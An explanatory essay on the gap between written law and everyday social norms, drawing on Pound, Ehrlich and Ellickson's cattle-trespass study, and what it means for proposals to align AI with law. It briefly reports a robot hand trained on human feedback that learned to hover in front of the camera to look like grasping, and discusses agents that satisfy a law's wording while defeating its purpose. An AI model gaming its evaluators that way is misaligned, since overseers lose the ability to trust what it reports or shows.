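# The gap between written law and everyday social norms, and what it means for teaching norms to AI from legal text

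## Legal text, social norms and what a model can learn from each

Written law and social norms both govern how people treat each other. Officials write and publish the law. People learn social norms from each other, mostly through example and complaint, and rarely write them down. The two overlap a good deal, since both forbid theft and assault, but each also forbids some things the other allows.

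Some norms have no law behind them. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 rules of thumb from crowd workers, including "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." A city noise ordinance might cover a very loud blender, but no statute makes it rude to run one that early.

There are also laws that few people follow. Around 1910, the statutes of most American states allowed divorce only where one spouse had wronged the other, by cruelty for instance. Courts were supposed to turn away couples who had arranged the case between themselves, but couples did so anyway. The American jurist Roscoe Pound described how in a 1910 article, which Decoux translated into French in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*. Husband and wife divided the property out of court and agreed that one would accuse the other of mental cruelty. The newspapers printed the facts, but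 the judgment still took effect.

The gap between written law and social norms now matters in practice for AI because some researchers propose that AI systems learn a society's values from its law. How well that could work depends on how many of the rules people actually follow are recorded in legal texts, and in what form.

### What the terms mean

Legal text means statutes, regulations, published court decisions and legal commentary. Codified law is the part enacted as written rules. Legislatures pass statutes, and agencies issue regulations under powers granted by statute. The same bodies amend or repeal these rules on a date anyone can look up, and until then a rule remains law however few people obey it. Judges change the law more slowly, by settling one dispute at a time in decisions that later courts follow, narrow or overrule. Judges also decide what legal standards mean, which are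 deliberately open requirements such as "reasonable care". Police, prosecutors, regulators and private people who sue enforce the law, and penalties range from damages and fines to prison.

A social norm is an informal rule of conduct that members of a group expect of each other and enforce themselves. Nobody enacts it, it has no official wording or repeal date, and it fades when enough people stop minding violations. Enforcement is local, takes little effort and leaves hardly any written record. A neighbour woken by a blender bangs on the wall, complains to the people across the hall, or weeks later declines to take in a parcel for the blender's owner, rather than suing.

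What people do can differ from what they approve of. Nearly everyone interrupts, for example, even though nearly everyone thinks it is rude. A model trained only on records of behaviour would learn that interrupting is fine, while one trained only on opinions would learn that it is rare. Researchers usually call patterns in what people do descriptive norms, and patterns in what they approve of prescriptive norms. Lay judgement, meaning what people without legal training think is careless, fair, binding or wrong, belongs with prescriptive norms.

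Forbes and colleagues had their workers label each action for how good or bad it was, how much cultural pressure surrounded it, and whether it was legal. The labels were often correlated, with illegal acts tending to be ones that people condemned and felt strong pressure to avoid. But some acts that the workers judged good or bad carried no pressure, and some morally neutral ones carried a lot. The researchers offer their charts of these patterns only as illustration, because they had to treat ranked labels as numbers to draw them. Their decision to use legality to represent prescriptive norms, meaning what one ought to do, is more open to question, since the law and the public's sense of what one ought to do had already diverged in the divorce example.

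### Pound and Ehrlich

"Law in Books and Law in Action", an article by Pound, gave the gap its best-known name. It opens with Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn digging a tunnel to free Jim. Tom has read that prisoners dig with case-knives, so the boys use knives until their hands blister. Tom then asks Huck for another knife, Huck hands him a pickaxe, and Tom goes to work without a word. In Pound's view, lawyers had always done the same. When an old rule stopped working, they kept its wording and quietly did something else. For example, the old form of action for misappropriated property required the plaintiff to have lost the goods and the defendant to have found them. Pound cites a nineteenth-century American case report in which the pleadings met this requirement with a fiction that the plaintiff had carelessly mislaid a hundred wagonloads of goods and the defendant had happened to find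 them.

Most of the article concerns Pound's own day. It compares doctrine, the rules and tests that courts and legal textbooks state, with what officials did:

- Textbooks held that nobody might interrogate a prisoner before trial. Police and prosecutors practised the "third degree" daily, with hunger and sometimes torture, on suspects who were poor and friendless. A rich man under suspicion of breaking antitrust law got the textbook version.
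- Courts professed to strike down a statute only where it clashed with the constitution beyond reasonable doubt. In five years American courts struck down 377.
- When injured workers sued, doctrine often favoured the employer. Juries tended to follow the public feeling that industry should bear the cost of its accidents, and appeal courts kept meeting verdicts that the law did not support.
- In disputes over rights of way, judges recited one test and, on Pound's reading of the facts, frequently decided by asking whether granting the right would be plainly unjust.

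These examples show two kinds of departure from written law, with different consequences for anyone who wants to learn from legal text. In the constitutional and right-of-way cases, the departure took place inside published decisions, where a patient reader could detect it by comparing the stated test with the outcomes, as Pound did. The third degree took place in police cells, and the jury reasoned in private after a judge had read out legally correct instructions. Pound points out that the report of such a jury trial will show that the court decided the case according to law. In both of these instances, the written record omits the rule people actually followed and gives another in its place.

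Pound's examples also differ morally. Collusive divorce spread because public feeling had changed and the statutes had not, while the third degree spread because its victims were weak. A system that learned always to prefer practice over doctrine would pick up the abuse of the third degree along with the humane correction of collusive divorce.

Eugen Ehrlich was a professor of Roman law at Czernowitz in Bukovina, a province on the eastern edge of the Austrian empire. Armenians, Germans, Jews, Romanians, Russians, Ruthenians, Slovaks, Hungarians and Roma lived there. In a passage reproduced in *‘Global Bukovina’* (Rabault, 2024), Ehrlich wrote that a cursory look would show each group following entirely different rules in everyday dealings. Family life was one of his main examples. A conventionally trained lawyer, by contrast, would have placed all nine groups under one Austrian civil law.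 Ehrlich founded a seminar in 1910 to collect the groups' rules and published a general theory of them in 1913.

*Eugen Ehrlich, Living Law, and Plural Legalities* (Nelken, 2008) defines Ehrlich's term "living law" in the standard way, as "the law which dominates life itself", whether or not anyone has put it into legal propositions. Ehrlich proposed to find it in contracts and other working documents, and by directly observing commerce, custom and "associations", his word for any lasting group with an internal order, such as a family, a farm or a bank. He included associations that the state ignored or disapproved of. His examples of living law include young people handing their wages to their parents and businessmen not insisting on payment from their debtors.

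Ehrlich also argued, contrary to the usual account, that debtors pay mainly because they want to keep their promises and only secondarily because a creditor could sue. Ziegert (1998), in *A Note on Eugen Ehrlich and the Production of Legal Knowledge*, quotes his description of the text of farm leases as a "barbed-wire fence of paragraphs" in which a tenant could hardly move. But the tenant gets on very well, according to Ehrlich, because people with practical business to do prefer to deal peaceably with each other.

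Pound's law in action is the work of officials and institutions such as courts, police and juries. Ehrlich's living law needs no state at all, which is why Ziegert calls it far more radically sociological than the American idea. Better records of official practice, such as interrogation transcripts or settlement terms, would close a good part of the gap that Pound described. They would do little to close the gap between written law and Ehrlich's living law, because officials are not ordinarily involved in the latter.

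The idea of living law needs careful handling. Nelken observes that the definition is largely advice on where to look, and that the examples have little in common except that elite lawyers in Vienna probably did not know about them. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen objected early on that Ehrlich gave the name of law to whatever groups in fact practised, even where it contradicted the Austrian code. People in Bukovina also relied on official law more than the province's reputation suggests. Fuchs (2021), in *Litigious Bukovina*, examined the monarchy's court statistics and press reports and found an extraordinarily high rate of lawsuits there, which he attributes to precarious economic conditions and, most likely, to unintended effects of civil procedure reforms. This finding is compatible with the narrower claim that matters here, that people can sue each other often and still run their households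 and trades by rules that no code contains. Robert Ellickson later studied that sort of order in detailed fieldwork.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model learns by prediction. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the true continuation becomes a little more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Forbes and colleagues trained their own norm-predicting model on the standard form of this objective, which treats the probability of a text as a product of such predictions:

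$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or how often the thing it describes happens. Training rewards the model for matching the text. A model trained on many examples of "it is rude to" followed by a description of noise at night will assign a higher probability to similar continuations, and will often extend the pattern to noises that were not in its training text. A model trained only on nuisance judgments will instead produce text about injunctions and damages.

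This is why the mix of documents matters. Suppose a corpus takes a share $w_k$ of its text from each source $k$: court decisions, say, or advice columns. After a run of words $c$, a model that fits the corpus well gives the next token $y$ roughly the probability

$$p(y\mid c)=\sum_k w_k(c)\,p_k(y\mid c),\qquad w_k(c)\propto w_k\,p_k(c)$$

Each source influences the model's answer according to its share of the corpus and how typical the preceding words are of that source. Phrasing a question in everyday English therefore increases the influence of documents written that way, even when they make up a small part of the corpus. But a source that isn't in the corpus contributes nothing, however the question is phrased.

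In an invented example, 995 of 1,000 quarrels between neighbours over noise end with a conversation, and five end in a published judgment. A corpus of judgments contains only those five. More training on it moves a model's estimate of how often such quarrels go to court towards 100%, rather than the true figure of one in 200. Real models also have to infer the 995 from the five, but they do better than this arithmetic implies, because they generalise and because judges describe a good deal of ordinary life in their rulings, quite often including the conversation that failed to settle the quarrel.

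Large legal corpora contain many kinds of text. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) collects about 256 gigabytes of English-language material from 35 sources, most of it American. It includes statutes and regulations, court opinions, parties' filings, agency publications, contracts, casebooks for law students and records of legislative debate. Ehrlich proposed looking for living law in contracts like these. The court opinions also contain offensive language, because judges in discrimination cases commonly spell out the slurs and obscenities in the evidence.

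The collection also contains norms that none of its documents need to state. Courts generally let people who report a sexual assault sue under a pseudonym, and they keep the names of minors out of public judgments. Henderson and colleagues argue that a model can learn such context-dependent privacy rules from the pattern of what courts disclose and withhold, and they demonstrate ways of doing it. This supports using legal text to teach norms, since it shows that the text can convey practice as well as stated rules. However, the practice is that of judges, clerks and lawyers handling documents. The same rules of discretion also keep whole areas of life out of the public record. Juvenile criminal records are largely confidential, and American immigration and Social Security disability applications are not public because of what they would reveal.

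### Three kinds of error

A model that learned about social life mainly from such a corpus could make errors of omission, missing norms that the corpus doesn't contain, as in the blender example. The corresponding measure is coverage, the share of everyday norms that legal text addresses at all.

Distortion is a different fault, in which legal text addresses the conduct but gives a rule other than the one people follow or think right. A model trained on the divorce statutes and judgments of 1910 would wrongly learn, from thousands of consistent documents, that American marriages ended because of cruelty. Accuracy measures how closely legal text, where it addresses conduct, matches what people do or think right. A single rule can match one and not the other. On the third degree, for example, the textbooks were wrong about what the police did but right about what most people would have wanted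 them to do.

Measures of coverage and accuracy can both miss misplaced emphasis. Every clause in Ehrlich's lease may be valid, enforceable and correctly reported, yet someone who knew farming only from leases would think that landlords and tenants routinely serve notices and claim forfeits. Formal remedies are rare, but they look normal because they are what people write down. A model with this fault, asked what to do about rent that is a week late, would draft a notice of default, while most landlords would call the tenant.

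## The view that law is the best record of a society's values

Researchers who want AI systems to learn values from law generally accept that the law leaves a good deal out, but they consider it a better source than the alternatives. An AI system has to get its values from somewhere, and in their view other sources, such as opinion surveys, moral philosophy and the convictions of an AI company's staff, have no authority over people who disagree with them.

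### Nay's argument

John Nay, a researcher in law and computing at Stanford, made this case at length in *Law Informs Code* (2023), a law review article he first circulated in 2022. He starts from a difficulty in machine learning. Developers train many AI agents by rewarding good actions, but they can score only a small sample of the situations an agent will meet, and the score is always a stand-in for what people want. In one example, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with rewards from a human evaluator who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Writing explicit rules doesn't solve the problem either. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. Their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations when run on the same driving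 data.

According to Nay, lawyers have long faced the same difficulty. People writing a contract or a statute cannot foresee every situation it will have to cover. So one group writes a directive, another interprets it when a new case comes up, and everyone revises it based on the results. Nay says this process turns "opaque human goals and values into legible directives".

Nay's argument relies heavily on legal standards, as opposed to rules. A rule against driving faster than 60 miles an hour is clear, but a driver who obeys it may reach the hospital too late to save a passenger. A requirement to drive reasonably covers that emergency and others that nobody thought of. Nay compares a rule to a hand-written "if-then" statement in a program, which needs no data but breaks easily. He compares a standard to what a model learns from many examples, which is approximate but flexible. Courts have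 already produced such examples by deciding thousands of cases about what standards such as "reasonable care" require. His main illustration is fiduciary duty, the obligation of trustees, company directors and investment advisers to act loyally and carefully for the people they serve, even in situations their contract doesn't cover. He suggests training models on case law and regulatory guidance about this duty.

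An AI agent that serves its user perfectly may still hurt everyone else, so Nay wants public law, the law that governs society at large, to set the limits. Philosophers and economists have never agreed on how to combine the values of millions of people, but democracies do it by making laws. Nay therefore calls law "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed", but concedes that it also reflects who has held political power.

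Nay thinks the alternatives to law fail mainly because they provide no accepted way to settle disagreements. Moral theories contradict each other, and no institution chooses between them or updates the one chosen. Surveys of moral judgement go out of date almost at once, and nobody has to accept their results. If developers simply choose the values themselves, the public has no say. People who dislike a law can at least complain to an elected representative, and a court can give a final answer about what the law requires. Nay also argues that companies have a stronger motive to deploy an AI system that knows the law than one that maximises morality, because they want to avoid liability.

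Nay also considers legislation better evidence of what citizens think than opinion polls. He follows the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that legislators who misread public opinion risk their jobs. Polls rarely cover local or obscure questions, and their results depend on the wording. A ban on using a phone while driving, by contrast, reveals a judgement that the practice is too dangerous. Nay calls law "an engine, and a camera" because it shapes conduct and records values, and describes public law as a "high-fidelity lens" on society's values.

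The argument from incomplete instructions is convincing, but it does not favour law over social norms. Nay takes the comparison with contracts from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who instead concluded from it that AI systems need the technical means to do what people do naturally, which is to treat their community's view that an action is wrong as a reason against it. Communities mark actions as wrong through gossip and disapproval as well as through statutes. Nay's preference for law therefore rests on law's authority and its quality as evidence.

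Nay's *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (September 2025) restates the argument much more briefly and largely in the same words. Some of the edits weaken the claim. The paper calls public law "a lens" on society's values and drops the earlier description "high-fidelity". It also says that law "uniquely has the potential" to address the problem of aligning AI, or getting it to act as people want, whereas the 2023 version said that law "uniquely fulfills" the requirements for doing so.

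The engineering plan has changed more. The earlier article proposed embedding legal concepts and standards in AI generally, while the later one proposes specialised legal and regulatory agents that act as guardrails for other AI agents. (By then Nay had founded the company Norm Ai and become its chief executive.) Legal text has to teach less for a guardrail than for a general moral education, since a program can check whether a planned action is illegal without information about how neighbours treat each other. But Nay kept the passage that ranks legislation above polls, so he still holds that law is the better record of what citizens value.

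### Legal alignment as a lower bound

By 2026 Nay's proposal had become part of a wider field. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey that field on behalf of seventeen authors from law and computer science. Gillian Hadfield is one of them, and so is Peter Henderson, who led the work on *Pile of Law*. They define legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and they divide the research into three pathways:

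- The content of law can serve as a target. A coding agent that builds a website would respect copyright, whether or not copyright law formally applies to AI agents.
- Legal methods of interpretation can guide a system's reasoning. An agent told only to "respect privacy" could compare earlier cases and ask what the instruction was for.
- Legal institutions can serve as a blueprint. A personal assistant that handles money would follow the principles that bind human agents and fiduciaries: stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when instructions are unclear.

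The first argument for this view is legitimacy. AI companies now write the documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution, and the public has had little say in them. Legislatures and courts, at least in principle, work in the open and give reasons, and the public can influence what they do.

Kolt and colleagues also argue that law gives more detailed guidance than company documents. Courts test legal rules in real disputes, and each decision adds to the guidance. A company document might explain a principle such as "uphold fairness" with a few short scenarios, although the researchers acknowledge that these documents are getting longer. Legislatures also amend the law and judges reinterpret it, so a system designed to follow it would have a target that updates without the developer's involvement. However, the survey concedes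 that legislators often react late to new technology.

The argument from detail is strongest for conduct that people take to court. From thousands of decisions on negligent driving, a model can learn a great deal about negligent driving but nothing about whether to let another car merge. The survey acknowledges that law is often silent on important moral questions and "encodes only a small subset of a community's values". Its authors think law would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to govern people in many areas of private and public life.

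This is why they call legal alignment a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, meaning that obeying the law is necessary for acting well but not sufficient. An AI agent that commits fraud has failed, however helpful it is otherwise, but an agent that breaks no law may still be rude, disloyal or bad for its user's health. Other methods have to cover what the law leaves out. Nay is more ambitious and wants law to be the core framework, with ethics as a secondary effort.

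Strictly speaking, a lower bound would require every acceptable action to be legal, and the survey gives exceptions. Courts excuse some violations on grounds of necessity, and civil disobedience can be admirable. According to the survey, a robustly aligned system would refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery. The survey also notes that legislators write most laws expecting only partial enforcement, so an autonomous car that never broke a traffic rule could disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers quietly endorse, such as speeding in a medical emergency.

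The two parts of the gap between law and norms affect the lower bound differently. Where norms restrict something the law doesn't address, as with the blender at 5 a.m., the lower bound still holds, because it was never meant to cover everything. Where the law forbids something that people tolerate or even expect, the bound is too strict. It works well for fraud and computer hacking, where law and public opinion largely agree, and those cases are the main concern behind the proposal.

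### Three different claims

A related proposal would require AI systems only to obey the law. Cullen O'Keefe, also a co-author of the survey, wrote "Law-Following AI" (2025) with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. Hernandez Delgado (2025) summarises and criticises their plan in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. Developers would build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for. The plan responds to a fear of "AI henchmen" that do whatever they are told.

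O'Keefe and co-authors base their proposal on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. They want a rule for AI agents similar to the one for employees, who break the law if they commit fraud, even on a manager's orders. The law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a legal person. Regulators would check the most sensitive systems, particularly those in government, before anyone deployed them. O'Keefe and co-authors also share Nay's view that law has more democratic origins than values picked by developers.

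Writers often conflate three claims: that AI should obey the law, that AI should reason as lawyers do, and that AI can learn a society's values from law. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023), for example, presents O'Keefe's early argument for obedience and Nay's argument about values one after the other as support for law-based approaches. Kolt and colleagues call legal rules a "source of normative content" and explain this almost entirely in terms of compliance, although the phrase sounds like a claim about learning values.

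The claims differ in what they require of an AI agent when a landlord asks it to deal with a tenant who is a week late with the rent. Obedience means not changing the locks where the law forbids it. Legal reasoning means being able to work out from the lease and the housing statute together how much notice the tenant must get. Learning values from law means having some idea, from legal text, of what landlords and tenants normally expect of each other. The agent could do the first two perfectly and still send a formal notice of default to a reliable tenant of ten years.

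The gap between law and norms barely weakens the claim about obedience. A ban on fraud is worth following however many people break it, and problems arise mainly in cases like the emergency drive to hospital. The claim about legal reasoning is also fairly safe, because the methods of legal reasoning apply to any written instruction, including a company's own constitution for its model. That claim is weaker when the interpreter has to rely on ordinary expectations to apply an open standard.

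The claim about learning values from law is the most open to challenge because it depends partly on what legal text contains. If legal text omitted many of a society's values or misstated them, the claim would be weaker, but the law would be just as binding.

### Does authority make law accurate?

Nay's strongest point in favour of law is that it can end a disagreement, because a court's judgment, unlike a survey result, is binding. That is a good reason for an AI system to defer to courts. It tells us little about people who never go to court. A referee's penalty decision is also final, but penalty decisions are a poor guide to how footballers usually tackle. Although legislatures had full authority to pass the American divorce statutes of 1910, the statutes were an inaccurate record of social norms.

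McAdams's argument about legislators bears on accuracy, and it is plausible for subjects that voters notice, such as phones in cars. It is weaker for old statutes, because politicians take a risk when they vote for an unpopular bill but usually not when they leave an unpopular 50-year-old law in place. Nay suggests that recent legislation is a more current guide to attitudes, and he treats how much weight each law deserves as an open research question. Researchers could hardly answer it without an independent measure of what people think, most obviously a survey. McAdams himself describes legislation as an aggregation of the polls that legislators relied on, weighted by their judgement of each poll, which would make the polls the underlying evidence.

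Nay also writes that where the law is silent, the silence "itself is useful information". It is some information, but it's hard to interpret because a collection of statutes doesn't show why the law is silent. Legislators may have left a subject alone because nobody cares about it, because people care a great deal and settle it among themselves, or because a constitution prevents them from regulating it, as American free speech protections do for much offensive talk.

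A defender of Nay can reply that he does not want AI to copy ordinary behaviour. He objects to data about how people act because it shows a "largely unethical" world, and in his scheme AI mostly learns from public law what not to do. This is a good reply where practice is worse than the law, as with the third degree. It also works for O'Keefe and co-authors, who need law to be binding but do not need it to describe society.

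It works less well for Nay's claim that law records the attitudes, norms and values of the governed, because a record of attitudes can be inaccurate, just as a record of behaviour can. Someone who drops every claim that law describes society can still use it as a source of limits, but has to look elsewhere to learn what people value.

Where the law doesn't cover a situation, Nay would let the AI's user choose an ethical framework for the AI, and he thinks AI should also try to predict the moral judgements of the people it meets. But many social norms protect people from those around them, so someone who wants to break such a norm is the wrong person to choose the values that replace it. Suppose a user wants to make a smoothie at 5 a.m. No law forbids running the blender, and the user sees nothing wrong with it. The AI might well predict that the neighbours will be angry, but nothing in Nay's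 proposal gives it a reason to take their anger into account.

### The letter and the spirit

Hernandez Delgado raises a different difficulty, which applies even where the law covers a situation. O'Keefe and co-authors leave it largely open whether AI should follow the letter of the law or its spirit, and Hernandez Delgado sees problems with both. An agent trained to satisfy the letter may find the closest action that the wording doesn't prohibit, and so defeat the law's purpose while complying with it. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for, which takes moral and social judgement. Hernandez Delgado concludes that following the spirit in practice "collapses back into value alignment", the problem that law was supposed to avoid.

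Suppose a town forbids residents to run any motor at home before 7 a.m. An agent following the letter of the rule would switch off refrigerators and the machines that some people with sleep apnoea use to breathe at night, because both have motors. It would also permit drumming, since a drum has no motor. To follow the spirit of the rule, the agent has to understand that the town wanted its residents to sleep, and it needs a sense of how much noise neighbours put up with at that hour, neither of which is in the ordinance.

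The objection is right that social judgement is involved, but "collapses" is too strong. What a noise ordinance is for is a much narrower question than what is good, and people who disagree about morality in general can often agree on the answer. Legal text also helps to answer it, because judges explain the purpose of statutes in their opinions and legislators do so in debate.

Kolt and colleagues warn that an AI system that satisfies the wording of a rule while ignoring "background norms, practices, and conventions" could do harm, and they suggest training systems in accepted methods of legal reasoning. They also consider whether a system could come to treat law as a standard for its own conduct, rather than as a list of penalties to avoid. Either way, the system needs social knowledge to apply those methods. Human judges acquire theirs mostly outside the law, by growing up among other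 people. Nay's programme also depends on this knowledge, since he names following the spirit of the law as one of his primary goals. A language model trained on a broad range of text would have some of this knowledge when interpreting the ordinance, while one trained mainly on legal text would have to reconstruct it from whatever judges and legislators happened to mention.

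## The view that everyday order rests mainly on norms outside the law

Nay's claim that law records a society's values assumes that written law stays fairly close to the rules people live by. Ehrlich had already doubted this in Bukovina. In 1982 the law professor Robert Ellickson studied cattle ranchers and their neighbours in northern California. He found that they settled their quarrels by their own rules, even where they knew the law was different. His 1991 book, *Order Without Law*, is the best-known statement of the view that everyday order rests mainly on norms outside the law.

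### The rancher and the farmer

Ellickson went to Shasta County to check a famous argument in economics. In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops, and asked what difference it makes whether the rancher is legally liable for the damage. He argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the liability rule determines who pays whom but not how the two men use their land. This is now known as the Coase theorem.

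Suppose, using invented figures, that the cattle would destroy $100 worth of crops a year and a fence would cost $60 a year. A rancher who is liable builds the fence because it is cheaper than paying damages. If he isn't liable, the farmer can pay him $80 a year to build it, which leaves each of them $20 better off. The fence goes up under both rules. If it cost $150 a year, nobody would build it under either rule.

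The argument assumes that both men know the law and can enforce it, or negotiate around it, for free. Economists call the costs of doing these things transaction costs. Coase knew that they can be high, but some of his followers thought they would often be trivial between two parties. If so, his story should describe real ranchers and farmers fairly well.

Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, tested this view in a place that had changed its liability rule many times. A 1945 California statute lets Shasta County's Board of Supervisors set the rule district by district. Most of the rural county is open range, where a cattle owner is generally not liable when his animals wander onto unfenced land, even if he was careless. When the board closes the range in a district, owners there become strictly liable, so they must pay for the damage even if they took every care. In 1973 the board closed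 56 square miles around Round Mountain. In February 1982 it rejected a petition to close another 96 square miles in the adjoining area around Oak Run. Ellickson could therefore compare neighbours on either side of a legal boundary, and ask people about life before and after a change in the law.

He carried out 73 interviews, most of them that summer. Twenty-eight were with landowners: 11 cattle ranchers, four farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small rural plots that had attracted retired people and migrants from the cities. The others were with people likely to deal with stray cattle in their work, including judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He checked what they told him against court files and against aerial photographs from 1973 and 1980.

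Ellickson himself lists the weaknesses of this evidence. His sample of landowners was small and not random, since he sought out people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or fought over the range law. He used no standard questionnaire, and he suspected that a few landowners had retold events to make themselves look better.

### What people thought the law was

The law of cattle trespass is more complicated than the two labels suggest. Even in open range, an owner has to pay if he deliberately drove his animals onto someone's land, or if they broke through a "lawful fence". A California statute defines such a fence as three tight strands of barbed wire on posts no more than 16½ feet apart. Owners of goats and pigs are strictly liable everywhere in the county.

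Ellickson met nobody, lay or professional, who had a complete working knowledge of these rules. Of the 25 landowners he asked, 21 knew whether they lived in open or closed range, though he thought this unusually high because the fight over Oak Run was only months old. In their simplified understanding, the cattleman "has the rights" in open range and the victim has them in closed range. Almost no one knew the exceptions. Two of the most sophisticated open-range ranchers did not know that a lawful fence improved a farmer's legal position.

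The legal specialists did worse in two respects. They thought an owner in closed range was liable only if he was negligent, probably because negligence governs much of American accident law. They also knew almost nothing about where the closed districts were. One insurance adjuster believed the whole county was closed range, and another thought the term just meant places with fences. Ellickson attributes their ignorance to lack of practice, since trespass claims hardly ever reached them.

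### How neighbours dealt with stray cattle

The rule that residents did use was that an owner answers for his animals, in open and closed range alike. They explained it in moral terms. One rancher compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that someone else's wife had cooked. Another, who was also a lawyer, said that a cattleman was "morally obligated to fence" to protect a neighbour's crops even in open range. When Kevin O'Hara's cattle destroyed a neighbour's corn, worth less than $100, he insisted on paying because he "felt responsible", and he said that the kind of range would have made no difference. (Ellickson gave most of the residents pseudonyms.)

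A second norm, which residents called "live and let live", softened the first by requiring them to put up with minor damage from an occasional stray. The victim telephoned the owner, who promptly collected the animal, apologised and thanked the victim for calling. Nobody regarded the call as a complaint, because the owner had a valuable animal on the loose.

This tolerance made practical sense. Every landowner in the study had found someone else's livestock on their land at least once, and deer did similar damage all the time. One rancher expected 30 or 40 deer in his hayfield each winter night. Most people expected to cause such losses as well as suffer them, since even ranchette owners with no cattle kept dogs that might harass a neighbour's animals. If the losses evened out over the years, everyone saved the trouble of claiming for them.

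Ranchers extended the same courtesy to strays that stayed for months. Separating one cow from a herd is a nuisance, so the two owners often agreed to leave it where it was until the next round-up. Its feed might cost the host $10 to $100, but even ranchers who knew the law entitled them to this money almost never asked for it.

Where losses did not even out, residents kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. It covered all their dealings with each other, including water, fence repairs, controlled burning and the volunteer fire department, so a farmer could forgive damage by a rancher's cattle if the rancher had helped him with water. Some residents liked being owed. When a rancher called Frank Ellis let his cattle eat several tons of Larry Brennan's hay, he offered to replace it from his own barn. Brennan, who didn't know he had a strong legal claim, refused, partly because he thought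 he should not have stacked hay on unfenced ground and partly because he preferred having Ellis in his debt.

Neighbours found it awkward to settle up with money. In Ellickson's example, a goat eats a neighbour's tomatoes, and the neighbourly response is for the goat's owner to help replant them, because offering cash would seem cold. Other cattlemen once rebuked a rancher just south of the county for setting a bad precedent by paying damages, even though he was in closed range and therefore legally liable.

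Residents used increasingly harsh sanctions against owners who ignored complaints. They started with gossip, which worked on most people because families who planned to stay for generations cared about their reputations. One man spread word that a cattle owner had been rude when collecting his strays, and got an apology. If gossip failed, the victim might drive the animals somewhere their owner would find it very hard to retrieve them. The next step was to threaten to kill the animals. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. Another rancher told a law enforcement official that he planned to castrate a troublesome bull. The official assured him of "deaf ears", and by his own account the rancher went ahead.

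Killing a trespassing animal is a crime in California, but local norms were more lenient than the law towards victims who retaliated. Those norms were also stricter than the law on cattle owners in open range. Ellickson thought fear of violence was one of the main reasons people kept their cattle under control, so he did not attribute their cooperation to neighbourliness alone.

### Who turned to the law

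Ranchers prided themselves on sorting out their own problems. Ranchette owners sometimes telephoned a county official, usually the animal control officer or the brand inspector, who would find a stray animal's owner and ask him to fetch it. Officials occasionally mentioned impounding or prosecution, but they were mostly bluffing. In most years the animal control office impounded no cattle.

Claims for money were rarer still. In most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over trespassing livestock or the cost of feeding strays. The two main insurers together received fewer than ten trespass claims in a typical year, often for shrubs that a ranchette owner's horse had trampled. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not remember any of them making such a claim in 20 years.

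Ellickson found only two cases around Round Mountain and Oak Run in which victims had gone to lawyers. In one, Tom Hailey discovered Curtis McCall's cattle on his land. McCall acted as if they had strayed. Hailey then found a block of the salt ranchers put out for their herds, and concluded that McCall had brought the cattle in and lied about it. A lawyer advised Hailey to seek compensation, and McCall paid a small sum.

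The other case began when Ellis's cattle broke through Doug Heinz's fence. Heinz kept three of them for three months without telling Ellis, then sent him a bill for their feed. Ellis refused to pay it and called him "boy". Heinz sued for $750 in small claims court. Ellis, who kept a lawyer on retainer, countersued for more than $11,000, accusing Heinz of shooting two cows. They settled for $400, including $100 towards Heinz's legal fees, and Ellis's insurer paid.

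In both cases the law favoured the victim, who had tried to settle privately first and had come to think the other man dishonest. The neighbours still disapproved, and described all four men in terms such as "bad apples" and "odd ducks". A former county supervisor told Ellickson, "Being good neighbors means no lawsuits."

Coase's prediction about land use therefore held up, since changing the liability rule did not change the fences, but the reason was the opposite of his. Ranchers and farmers ignored the law rather than bargaining around it, because learning and enforcing it cost more than the small amount of grass at stake was worth. Caplan (1992), in a review of the book, points out that this undermines a common policy argument. Economists usually argue that the state should choose the rule carefully when bargaining is expensive, but that does little good if the people concerned never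 learn what the rule is.

### Close-knit groups and contested whales

Ellickson drew from this evidence the general hypothesis that members of a close-knit group develop norms that maximise their joint welfare in workaday matters. A group is close-knit when power is broadly spread among its members and information about their conduct circulates easily, so that each can find out who has misbehaved and respond. Workaday matters are ordinary problems, such as fences and stray animals, rather than the basic rights that members need before they can deal with each other at all. Joint welfare is the total across members, who need not gain equally.

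Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, gives a narrower version that covers only wealth. The best norm minimises the sum of transaction costs and deadweight losses, which are the gains that members miss because a rule gives them the wrong incentives. Written as a formula, the hypothesis predicts the norm

$$n^{*}=\arg\min_{n}\,[\,T(n)+D(n)\,]$$

where $T(n)$ is what members spend on applying norm $n$ and arguing about it, and $D(n)$ is what they lose through bad incentives. A vague rule can fit each case closely, which reduces $D$, but it invites quarrels, which raise $T$.

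His test case was whaling between about 1750 and 1870. A whale could be worth more than $2,000, when an American family earned perhaps $700 a year. Two ships often had a claim to the same animal. For example, one crew might harpoon a whale that escaped and died days later beside another ship. No state governed the open sea, but whalers formed a tight community. They came from a few small ports and visited each other's ships in mid-ocean to exchange news and letters.

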